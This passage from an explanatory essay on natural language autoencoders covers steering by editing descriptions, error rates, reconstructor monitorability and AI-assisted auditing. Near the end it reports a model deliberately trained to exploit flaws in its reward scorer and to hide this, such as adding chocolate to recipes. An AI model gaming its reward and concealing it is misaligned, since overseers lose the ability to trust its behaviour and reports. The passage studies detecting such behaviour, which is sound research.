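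Editing the text gives some evidence that the words also have their usual meaning. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the description of its hidden state mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout, reconstructed a hidden state from each version of the text, and added the difference between the two to the model's hidden state. The model's next line changed as intended about half the time. Replacing the hidden state with the edited reconstruction had no effect on this model. That method did work consistently on an older model, at a layer already known to encode the planned rhyme.

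In another test, the model's instructions implied that it would be rewarded for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common, although the edit didn't mention odd numbers. But the experiment was fragile and apparently couldn't be reproduced on the public version of the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* adds that the result doesn't show that the hidden state is a belief about rewards, since editing a record of the instructions could have the same effect.

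*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) provides evidence that a verbalizer does more than guess the text that the model is reading. The paper applies one verbalizer to three versions of a model, each trained to conceal a different word. The text is the same each time, but the descriptions give three different answers, so the verbalizer must be using the hidden states.

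However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions often contain false claims about the text, and that the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details. For example, one description correctly gave a passage's topic as Korean historical records but included a source that doesn't appear in the passage.

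*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether the reconstructor can tell such errors from the truth. Given a hidden state, it preferred the correct description to one of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. But when the two descriptions differed by one false claim, it preferred the correct one only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this could easily be chance. Rewording a description without changing its meaning had very little effect, so a private code doesn't explain the result.

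Denamganaï tested only one autoencoder and treated the verbalizer's descriptions as true, although they may contain errors too. Still, the result makes sense, because the reconstructor is never trained to reject false descriptions. Training rewards text that leads to the right region of the hidden space, and a description with one wrong detail often leads to nearly the same point. The reconstructor's output therefore seems to depend on roughly the ordinary meaning of the words, but a mistake that would matter to a person may hardly change that output.

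Training can penalise false claims directly. Bazzani and Mossing had a language model check the descriptions during a short final phase of training, which made the descriptions' claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they used the checker throughout training, the descriptions became vague. A checker that only has the text also can't verify claims about the model's own reasoning, which are often the ones people care about most.

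Even a completely true description of one hidden state wouldn't explain how the network computed that state or what later layers do with it. *Describing the computation performed in a stack of transformer layers*, a forum post, proposes a version that describes the change between two layers instead, but this is still at an early stage.

### Readers who need help

How much people can hold in mind matters less when they can look things up, as in a large codebook. To explain one prediction on the Adult Income task, a reader needs only the rule that applies, which has at most nine conditions. A program can search the other 12,801 rules for cases where changing one feature changes the answer. The complete list is better than the short one for this search because it won't miss any of these cases.

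It is hard to know what to look for, particularly when there is a lot to search. A natural language autoencoder generates up to about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation at just one layer could produce five million tokens of text. Hardly anyone could read all of it, even though each description is easy to read.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore also tested AI readers. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes because it had learned that this raised its score. They then had an AI agent investigate the model, with different tools in different runs. When the agent could read the autoencoder's descriptions, it could discover why the model behaved this way without seeing the model's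 training data. Sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help it do this. The descriptions didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found.

Someone who reads the agent's final report learns something true and useful about the model, but it isn't clear that they have read the representation. A simulatability test could show how much they have understood. If they can predict the model's answers from the report alone, it has given them a coarse description they can use themselves. If they need the agent for every prediction, they can read the representation only with the agent's help and have to trust its account.

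Researchers could check that account in this experiment because they had planted the behaviour and knew its cause. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that nobody has this knowledge about a model in ordinary use. If an agent misreads the descriptions of that model, its report could be just as clear and convincing as a correct one, and people would have to test its claims another way, for example by intervening on the model.
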